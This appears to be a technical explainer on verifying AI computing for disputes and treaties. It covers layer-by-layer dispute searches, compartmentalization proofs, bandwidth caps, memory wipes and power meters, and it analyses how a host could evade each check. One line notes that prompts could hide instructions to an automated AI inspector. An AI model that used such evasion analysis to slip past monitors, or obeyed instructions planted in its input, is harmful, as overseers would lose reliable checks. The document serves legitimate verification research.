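Suppose the licensed model has 80 layers, as Llama-2-70B does. Each verifier runs the finished text through the model, hashes the values leaving each layer, and commits to the 80 hashes before the search starts. The verifiers agree on the input and disagree after layer 80. The referee compares their hashes at the middle of the disputed range and keeps the half that contains the disagreement.

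| Round | Hashes compared after layer | Match? | Layers still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Yes | 41–80 |
| 2 | 60 | No | 41–60 |
| 3 | 50 | Yes | 51–60 |
| 4 | 55 | No | 51–55 |
| 5 | 52 | Yes | 53–55 |
| 6 | 53 | Yes | 54–55 |
| 7 | 54 | No | 54 |

The referee then takes the agreed values from layer 53, checks the weights of layer 54 against the developer's commitment, and computes only layer 54. Any verifier whose hash differs from the hash of the referee's result was wrong.

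Doubling the number of layers adds only one round. If the verifiers instead regenerated a 1,000-fragment answer one fragment at a time, they would have 80,000 layer computations to search, and 17 rounds would be enough.

### Versions for large models

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* narrows the search to a single neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs. Each party commits to every activation, along with a hash of all the activations before it. Without those hashes, two runs could differ at one neuron and match at a later one, and the search might miss the first difference. In the last step, each party reveals the activations and weights that feed into the disputed neuron, and the referee accepts the party whose arithmetic is correct. The paper proves that the correct claim always wins if at least one party is honest, but it gives no timings.

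*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) measured some of the overhead of resolving disputes. Its system also covers training, so it first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operator, such as one matrix multiplication. The parties may disagree about which operator comes next, what went into it, or what came out. The referee can settle the first two from the model's description and the hashes. Only the third requires the referee to do arithmetic, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

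The parties save checkpoints at intervals during training, then rerun only the disputed stretch and save checkpoints closer together. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. Making honest results identical slows the computation more. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order, and it nearly doubled the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to answer. The library works only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, so it can't yet handle a model spread over many chips.

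*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows for rounding differences instead. The researchers measured how much each operator's results vary across four types of GPU, and their method searches for the first part of the model where two runs differ by more than that. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the search took 13 rounds. The challenger had to do 46 to 100 per cent of the computation in one run through the model. Splitting the disputed range into more than two parts reduces the number of rounds. On a smaller model, using 12 parts instead of two reduced it from about 11 to about 3.

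In the researchers' test on Qwen3-8B, normal service was only 0.3 per cent slower. But both versions compared used 32-bit numbers, which need more memory than the shorter formats most services use. The researchers also tried to change the model's output while staying within the measured limits, and every attempt failed. With worst-case limits calculated from the rules of computer arithmetic, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

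### When the search gives a wrong answer

The guarantee holds only if at least one party is honest. Suppose A falsifies layer 30 and B falsifies layer 60. The search stops at layer 30, where B is right, so the referee accepts B's result even though it is also false. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. H can protect itself by committing to its own intermediate values and joining the dispute as a third party, because an honest H would win against both A and B.

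*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each of its two provers does whatever earns it the most, instead of assuming honesty. This suits hired computing companies better than A and B, who also stand to gain or lose from the answer itself, so a fee for honest checking would have to compete with a four-million-dollar award.

If A and B tell the same lie, they don't disagree, so no search starts. This is unlikely when their interests are opposed, but a shared fault could have the same effect. Arun and colleagues want the servers to be unlikely to fail together, and give a shared data centre as an example of what to avoid. The auditing environment doesn't meet that condition because all the clusters are in one room, although using different chips and software reduces the risk.

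Honest parties must also be able to reproduce each other's results. If A and B compare exact hashes but their machines round differently, the search may stop at a harmless difference in the first layer and never reach the false value in layer 54. They therefore need identical arithmetic or an agreed tolerance for rounding differences.

### Finding a referee, and what it sees

Two companies can probably agree on an arbitrator with a suitable computer, but two rival states may not accept anyone. Yao and colleagues use a committee whose majority must be honest. If each state appointed half the members, the committee would deadlock, and any extra member would decide every dispute. The third cluster in Cankaya's auditing environment has the same problem, because its neutrality depends on the party that supplies it.

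A referee matters less when the disputed step is smaller. In a model like Llama-2-70B, many neurons have 8,192 incoming weights. At 15 seconds per weight, a person with a desk calculator could check one of these neurons in about 34 hours. Each state could do the calculation on any device it chose, without a referee, but both would see the weights and activations involved.

| Disputed step | Weights revealed | Share of the model | Disputes needed to reveal nearly all of it |
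|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | About 860 million | 1.2% | 80 |
| One large matrix multiplication | About 235 million | 0.3% | About 560, including smaller matrices |
| One neuron | 8,192 to 28,672 | Less than 0.0001% | About 7 million |

B can choose which step the search ends on, because it can falsify its own result at any layer. If the referee's data reached B, B could obtain nearly the whole model by starting 80 false disputes and losing them all. Searching down to a neuron prevents this but takes more rounds, about 23 for each fragment.

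The activations are harder to protect. At the model's first layer they correspond directly to the words of the input, so even a small disputed step could reveal part of A's records. The clusters should therefore run the search inside the auditing environment and release only the name of the party that was wrong. If they also released the number of the disputed layer, B's cluster could use it to leak about 6 bits of secret information per dispute.

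A zero-knowledge proof of the disputed step could replace the referee and hide the data. H would have to prove only one layer instead of the whole run. Yao and colleagues include a related option, in which the host proves that one operator's result lies within the calculated limits. But a proof for a whole-number version of the model wouldn't settle a dispute about the rounded arithmetic that H used.

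### Must both verifiers pass an answer?

A and B also need a rule for whether to accept an answer while they find out why the verifiers disagree about it. They could accept an answer only if both verifiers pass it, or accept it if either one does. The table assumes that each verifier passes 10 per cent of false answers, rejects 1 honest answer in 10,000, and makes its mistakes independently of the other.

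| Rule | False answers accepted | Honest answers rejected | Who can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | Either company, by reporting a false failure |
| Either may pass | 19% | 1 in 100 million | H and either company together |

The looser rule is unsafe for the damages estimate. If A bribed H to raise the figure, A's verifier could pass it, and the figure would be accepted despite B's objection. The stricter rule prevents this but gives B a veto.

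In Cankaya's auditing environment, a split verdict leads to an investigation rather than a finding against the host. A and B could build on this with separate conditions for accepting a figure and for blaming H. They would accept the figure only if both verifiers passed it or B lost the search. They would penalise H only if both verifiers failed the figure or H lost the search. Neither company could then impose a false figure or a false accusation by itself.

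B could still cause a delay. Yao and colleagues discourage groundless challenges by making the challenger put down a deposit that it loses if the host was right. The size of the deposit depends on how quickly the parties can settle disputes. If a single objection could block the award for good, B would gain up to $4 million from a false one. If the search took a day, B would gain only a day's interest, about $550 at 5 per cent a year. A deposit of a few thousand dollars would then be enough, and B could afford to lose it if its verifier had malfunctioned.

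Deposits are unlikely to restrain states in the same way. A state that wanted to delay a finding could treat the money as a small expense, so the agreement would need to limit how many disputes each side may lose.

### About 110 false alarms a year

Even a reliable verifier raises many false alarms when it checks thousands of answers a day. At 3,000 checks a day and one false alarm in 10,000, the yearly total is

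3,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 110.

That is about one every three days for each verifier, or nearly 220 a year for both.

These alarms could hide a small amount of cheating. If H falsified 10 of its million answers each day, random checks would find about 11 falsified answers a year. B's verifier would then report about 121 failures instead of 110, but the total could easily vary by 10 from year to year by chance.

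Comparing the two verifiers' results makes the cheating much easier to detect. If their false alarms are independent, both will wrongly fail the same answer only about once in 90 years, so 11 joint failures in a year would be strong evidence of a problem on H's side or a bug that both verifiers share. But if A were shielding H, A's verifier would pass those 11 answers, and B's failures would look like ordinary false alarms. A and B therefore need to search for the disputed step whenever their verifiers disagree, even though most disagreements will be harmless.

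The parties also need good evidence that false alarms are this rare. They would need about 30,000 honest test runs with no alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. To expect fewer than one false alarm a year with the same confidence, they would need about 3.3 million clean runs, or three years of testing at 3,000 a day. Yao and colleagues report no false alarms in their tests, but they warn that new chips or software may exceed the limits they measured. They suggest updating the limits after an honest dispute, but if the parties are opponents, H could use such updates to loosen the limits. A and B should therefore both test any new chip or software before H puts it into service.

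### From a rerun to an inspection

In the procedure Cankaya wants for telling error from malice, each step would reveal more than the last, but the proposal doesn't specify the steps. For A, B and H, they could be:

1. **Rerun the record.** Both verifiers repeat the computation on the same machines. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit, the disagreement will probably disappear. The parties log the fault and count it against the limit for whichever machine produced the wrong result.
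2. **Change the machines.** Each verifier repeats the work on spare hardware. If the disagreement disappears, the original hardware was probably at fault.
3. **Search for the disputed step.** This shows whose result is wrong and where, but not why.
4. **Open more records.** H supplies other answers from the same machine and the same hours to the auditing environment. Errors from a broken chip should affect all kinds of answers, whereas false answers that mostly favour A would suggest bribery.
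5. **Inspect the equipment.** Inspectors from both companies examine the seals, cables and chips, and take suspect parts to a laboratory.

Most disputes should end within the first three steps, which can all take place inside the auditing environment. The last two steps give outsiders more access, so B could start a dispute just to get inspectors into H's building. To discourage this, the side that lost the search should have to open its own equipment to inspection first. If B's verifier made the error, inspectors would start with B's equipment, and B would learn nothing about H.

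Even an inspection may not show whether a fault was deliberate. A broken chip and a sabotaged one can produce the same wrong number, and a careful cheat would keep its false answers within the normal rate of faults. Inspectors might find a hidden circuit or a broken seal but would still have to work out who was responsible. If someone had tampered with B's verifier, for example, H and A would be suspects, but B could have done it to frame them.

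Companies can often avoid the question by charging for errors whatever their cause. Yao and colleagues calculate that a penalty deters a host from substituting a cheaper model if

penalty > saving ÷ (*d* − *e*)

where *d* is the chance that a false answer leads to a penalty and *e* is the chance that an honest one does. If H saves one cent on each false answer and the verifiers check 0.3 per cent of answers, a penalty of $4 is enough. An honest H would pay about $440 a year for 110 false alarms, which it could treat as a cost of doing business. The formula also shows why false alarms matter: as *e* approaches *d*, the penalty needed grows without limit.

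The same approach could work for the damages estimate. If A offered H $500,000 to falsify the figure and both verifiers were almost certain to catch it, a penalty slightly above $500,000 would deter H. If an honest H had a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing by accident, it would expect to lose about $100. But the penalty shouldn't go to B, because B would then profit from a false alarm.

Rival states can't price errors this way, because the penalty for a breach may be the end of the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya treats the content of an investigation as partly political and leaves it out of the design. The paper asks which procedures from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control might carry over. The parties to an agreement would still have to decide who investigates,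 how much evidence is enough to call a fault deliberate, and whether the host may keep running its machines during the investigation.

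## Checking that nothing forbidden or undeclared ran

H could pass every challenge and win every dispute while training a forbidden model, because challenges test only work that H listed or data that crossed a tap. If some of H's machines train a model and keep it in their own memory, H can leave the work out of its manifest, and the taps have no data to hash. Cankaya and colleagues' taps don't cover this case, so it needs other checks.

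The host could also describe real work falsely in its declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning parts of a declared job and checking that the declaration meets constraints that a false declaration couldn't meet. For training, the host might have to start from verifiably random weights and take its data in a verifiably random order. For inference, which means running a finished model, it might have to use a model with a declared training history. The constraints should also prevent the host from passing off joined pieces of different training runs as one run. Baker and colleagues don't know which constraints would be sufficient.

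The most discussed rule allows inference and bans large training runs. Suppose A and B are now two states that have agreed on this rule, and H runs a data centre in a third country. If H won't let the states' verifiers read its programs, the verifiers can't search for training code. They see only hashes, file sizes and running times, so they need a difference between inference and training that is visible from outside and H can't disguise.

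### Dividing the work into small jobs

Reuter and co-authors, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a difference. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if the host can divide all its traffic into pairs, each made up of an input *x* and an output *y*, so that in every pair:

- *x* is no larger than an agreed size,
- *y* is no larger than an agreed size, and
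- computing *y* from *x* takes no more than an agreed number of operations.

Every job starts from the same frozen copy of the model's weights and code. H commits to this copy beforehand, so it doesn't count as input. Answering a question easily fits within such limits. A token is one of roughly 200,000 possibilities and takes about 18 bits, so even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes.

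With one data centre and one verifier, a check could work like this:

1. H commits to the frozen copy.
2. Taps hash everything that enters and leaves each group of machines.
3. H divides the day's traffic into pairs and commits to the division.
4. The verifier picks pairs at random.
5. H loads the frozen copy and one chosen input into an isolated machine, which runs the job.
6. The verifier compares the hash of the output with the tap's record and checks the sizes and the running time.

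The verifier doesn't read the data, so H can build the isolated machine itself. The verifier can multiply the running time by the machine's top speed to get the most computing the job could have used, provided it has checked how many chips the machine contains.

Training doesn't fit because each step starts from the weights the previous step changed. If H trains a model with a trillion parameters on a trillion tokens and presents the whole run as one job, the input is about 2 terabytes, a million times larger than the longest prompt, and the job takes at least a million times more computation.

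H could instead present each training step as a separate job. The frozen copy doesn't contain the changed weights, so H would have to supply them as input and return the new ones as output. The weights and the optimiser's internal values together take 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, according to figures in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. That comes to 8 to 16 terabytes, or 4 to 8 million times the size of the prompt. H would have to make up that whole difference by compressing the data or cutting it into smaller pieces. Reuter and co-authors argue that a data centre couldn't pass their protocols while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to defeat them.

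Random checks work much better here than they did for the damages estimate. If H falsified 1,000 of a million pairs a day, 3,000 checks would again probably catch it. At 2 megabytes each, the falsified pairs could move only 2 gigabytes a day, so moving 8 terabytes of weights and optimiser values once would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years.

The limits will be hard to keep low, because customers want to use images, video and longer prompts. An hour of video can take up a gigabyte, 500 times the size of the million-token prompt. Each increase in the limits narrows the gap between inference and training.

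H will also need to replace the frozen copy when it installs a new model or corrects a fault. If H could do so every hour, each new copy could contain weights that H had trained a little further. A and B would have to restrict replacements or check each new copy against a list. Fine-tuning models for customers is also a problem, since even a small training run changes the weights. H might have to do that work on separate machines under different checks.

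The test also covers only traffic. It doesn't show whether an approved-looking job helped with fraud, and it doesn't detect training inside one group of machines that exchanges nothing with the others, so each group has to be too small to train a large model by itself.

Adding a second relying party is fairly easy, because neither verifier needs to see the content. A and B could choose pairs by joint coin flip. Each could then compare the output with the hashes from its own taps and time the isolated machine independently.

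### Approved lists and automated inspectors

Verifiers can check more rules if machines they trust are allowed to read H's code and data. Even then, they can't reliably recognise every training program, because H could disguise the code or use a new method. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect test for what an arbitrary program does.

Challenged jobs are easier to check against an agreed list of what H may run. In Cankaya's example, the parties approve each model together with its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps. A training program wouldn't be on the list, however well H disguised its code.

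The list doesn't show what H used an approved model for. Cankaya therefore wants AI agents inside the auditing environment to read the questions and answers and look for forbidden uses. Human readers would learn customers' secrets and couldn't keep up with the millions of jobs Cankaya expects the system to screen each day.

Forbidden uses are hard to define, as Cankaya acknowledges. A request for a persuasive political message could come from an election campaign or a covert influence operation, and the text might be the same. A customer could also hide instructions to the inspector in a prompt.

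Cankaya's design has one verifier. If A and B were both verifiers, they would have to run the same inspector with the same settings, because nothing leaves the auditing environment unless the clusters agree. But if A trained the inspector, A could have taught it to overlook certain requests. B would be safer if each state supplied an inspector and every cluster ran both. The room could then release two verdicts, though each additional verdict is another chance to leak a bit of H's data.

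### Limiting how fast data can move

Limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, also rely on the difference in size between answers and updates to a model's weights, and they don't require anyone to read or recompute anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of Cankaya and colleagues' paper on taps, credits Scher and Thiergart with exploring in 2024 how network equipment could enforce such limits.

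Suppose one rack of H's machines has to send a one-terabyte update to another, and each rack may send only 10 megabytes a second. The transfer takes

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, the machines share an update after every step. If a step normally takes 30 seconds, H would complete less than one a day instead of 2,880. Training methods that need little communication weaken this bound, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that it may do little against reinforcement learning, much of which consists of inference.

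The company Lucid Computing has designed a data centre around bandwidth limits. The operator divides its machines into pods, each just large enough to run a model of an agreed maximum size. In Lucid's example, a pod is a rack of 72 GPUs. A device limits the traffic on each pod's outside link, and a router sends every customer request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to work together on a training run.

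The limit has to leave enough bandwidth for customer traffic. Lucid estimates that a busy pod receives at most 5 to 6 megabytes of text a second, including packaging, but 30 to 60 megabytes a second when many requests contain images. It recommends a limit of 125 megabytes a second in each direction. At that rate, the one-terabyte update would take a little over two hours instead of 28 hours.

Lucid estimates that its design would make training at least 350 times slower for a model ten times the size of today's largest. A run that would otherwise occupy 440 pods for three months would take about 87 years. This is partly because the data for training such a model would fill the memory of 36 to 71 pods. The estimate is meant to favour a cheater, but an AI system produced the calculation, and Lucid has not yet built the design or had anyone attack it. Lucid accepts that the guarantee is weaker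 for models smaller than today's largest and for entirely new training methods.

The operator also has to reorganise its service. Pods may only answer requests, so a model that needs to search the web or run code has to pass the task to a program outside the pod, which sends the result back as a new request. Lucid describes this as the heaviest burden on developers. It predicts that ordinary text services would adapt fairly easily, but that research that depends on interactive debugging or unusual code would be disrupted more.

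Lucid suggests that two opposing parties each supply a traffic limiter, with the two installed one after the other. The stricter limit then applies, so B is protected even if A's limiter lets extra data through. The router is harder to share. Lucid proposes that all parties agree on its design, but they would still have to trust a single device. A and B could reduce this problem by using a joint coin flip to generate the router's random choices and checking that the router followed them.

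### Checking and wiping memory

A rack could keep training between transfers and build up a large change to the weights in its own memory. Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional source of evidence independent of the taps. H commits to what a machine's memory contained at a given moment, and the verifier can later demand those contents and check whether declared work explains them. Unlike a tap, a memory challenge could reveal a half-trained model that hadn't left the rack.

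Wiping the memory destroys a hidden model even if nobody has found it. It also makes bandwidth limits more effective. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send 864 gigabytes in a day. If H wipes it daily, the rack loses its work before it can finish sending a one-terabyte update.

After each wipe, H has to reload the approved model. Reloading would also take 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, so the rack would need a fast one-way link from a store that contains only approved files.

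Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments that fill a machine's memory and then test randomly chosen locations. Filling a rack's 500 terabytes over a network would take two to three hours, so the company has the machine generate the data from a short starting number. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier values, so the machine cannot calculate a missing value directly.

A cheating host could leave part of the memory unfilled and try to rebuild a value when the verifier asked for it, so the verifier sets a time limit. Amodo Design assumes that a reply takes at most one millisecond, in which its processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. The verifier asks only for values that take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild, so a host that hadn't stored one would answer too late. This works only if no faster machine is helping the host. The host also has to fill all the connected machines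 at the same time; otherwise it could move a hidden model from one to another.

Many of the hashes serve only to make others hard to rebuild. In one calculation, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single structure would require roughly 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold and take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller structures is much faster. Amodo Design now estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting disks. It corrected its original results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

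In the first test, Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte disk. The disk's speed averaged about 170 megabytes a second, compared with an advertised 4,000, so the job took roughly an hour and a half. Multiplying that by 15 for a system with 15 terabytes of storage gives about 24 hours, though the company notes that writing to several disks at once might be faster. A forum author has read the test as showing that a rack takes about 24 hours to wipe and still has more than 100 terabytes left unwiped, but Amodo Design didn't wipe a rack.

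The forum author's other figure is the total capacity that the disks in a rack keep in reserve. Normal software can't reach this capacity, but an owner who rewrote the disks' control software might. Amodo Design expects that a minimal operating system could leave less than one gibibyte unwiped in total, but has yet to show this on a large machine. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

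Disks cause most of the delay and probably most of the uncertainty, so keeping them outside the racks would help. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up 3 per cent of the machines' time, whereas one of 24 hours would leave no time for customers.

### Accounting for all the computing

Another approach, resource accounting, compares the work H declared with the most its machines could have done. If the declared work used 40 per cent of their capacity, undeclared work could have used up to 60 per cent. Inference often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while the chip waits for data from memory. To account for 99 per cent, H might have to fill the idle capacity with pointless calculations that the verifiers could check. These calculations would use electricity and could slow the service.

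Some agreements would need more than totals of computing use. Cankaya expects that measuring only the computing used to train a model, or the share of computing spent on training, would reveal too little about whether a state was secretly developing or using AI.

Electricity provides an outside measurement of how much computing took place, because every operation uses energy. A meter on the power cable doesn't rely on H's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive how much hidden computing one verifier could miss with such a meter. They describe the power that a machine draws as

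*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each one uses and *P*₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The meter shows only *P*. H can change *r* by choosing different number formats, data or chip speeds, so the same electricity could pay for a small amount of expensive computing or a large amount of cheap computing.

In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The range narrowed to 1.10–2.19 picojoules when the declared work was known to use 16-bit numbers. Hidden work could take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation if it used 8-bit numbers.

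Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The most hidden work the verifier can't rule out, as a share of the same capacity, is the smaller of

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

and

2 × (1 − *h*).

The first expression is the energy limit. H can use less energy on the declared work than it claims and use the difference for hidden work. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the machine's other power use. The second expression is the time limit, which includes a factor of 2 because the chip can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More declared work lets H justify using more energy but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both expressions give about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in 16-bit numbers.

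The formula assumes that H can make every choice in its own favour at once, which may not be possible. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity in a run that used the same energy as an honest one.

The verifier can lower the limit by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring how much energy it needs.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out |
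|---|---|
| The electricity used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at H's known chip speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two model workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold or empty during the measurement | 5.9% |

The 34 per cent limit applies only if energy use differs slightly at most between the verifier's hardware and H's, and if the verifier knows the clock speed, which affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work lowers the limit only to about 100 per cent.

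Kimpson and colleagues therefore conclude that no verifier can do this today. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed statement, the facility could fix the speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but none of these methods is ready for use. The researchers also took their measurements from the chips' own energy counters, not a separate meter, and they don't offer a formula for a whole data centre.

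A and B could each install a meter without revealing any prompts or weights. Rerunning the declared work is more intrusive. The energy used depends on the actual data, so each verifier's hardware would have to read those data in the auditing environment.

### What the verifiers learn

The methods that reveal least about H's work also leave the most possible explanations for it.

| Method | What A and B learn | What their machines must read | What H could still hide |
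|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of compartmentalization | Number, size and running time of jobs | Nothing but hashes | The purpose of a job; work inside one group of machines |
| Approved lists | Whether a challenged model and its code are on the list | Weights and code | Forbidden use of an approved model |
| Automated inspectors | Whether a challenged job broke a rule | Prompts and answers | Uses that the inspector doesn't recognise |
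| Bandwidth limits | Total traffic | Nothing | Training that needs little communication |
| Memory challenges | Whether declared work explains the memory | The contents of the memory | Work done between challenges |
| Memory wipes | Size of the memory and time of each wipe | Only the filling data | Work that leaves the machine before a wipe |
| Power meters | How much electricity H uses, and roughly how busy it is | Nothing, unless they rerun the work | Cheap computing disguised as expensive computing |

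To verify a ban on large training runs, A and B could combine small pods, bandwidth limits and frequent wipes, then test random jobs for compartmentalization. No customer's data would have to enter a machine that either state had chosen. If the agreement also banned particular uses of AI, H would have to let the verifiers' machines read some of its customers' prompts and answers.

### Computers nobody declared

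None of these methods can detect an undeclared computer, because A and B don't know where to install a tap, meter or traffic limiter. Undeclared computers also limit the value of stricter controls at declared sites. Suppose undeclared sites have one thousandth of the world's AI computing. Once the controls make training at declared sites 1,000 times slower, a cheat could train just as fast at the undeclared ones, and slowing the declared sites further would achieve little.

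Requiring a declared training history would help catch a model that was trained at a secret site and then brought to H's data centre to serve millions of customers. The model would have no history the verifiers could check, and it wouldn't be on the approved list. But its owner could still run it at the secret site, perhaps for a few military or intelligence users. To detect that, A and B would have to find the site.
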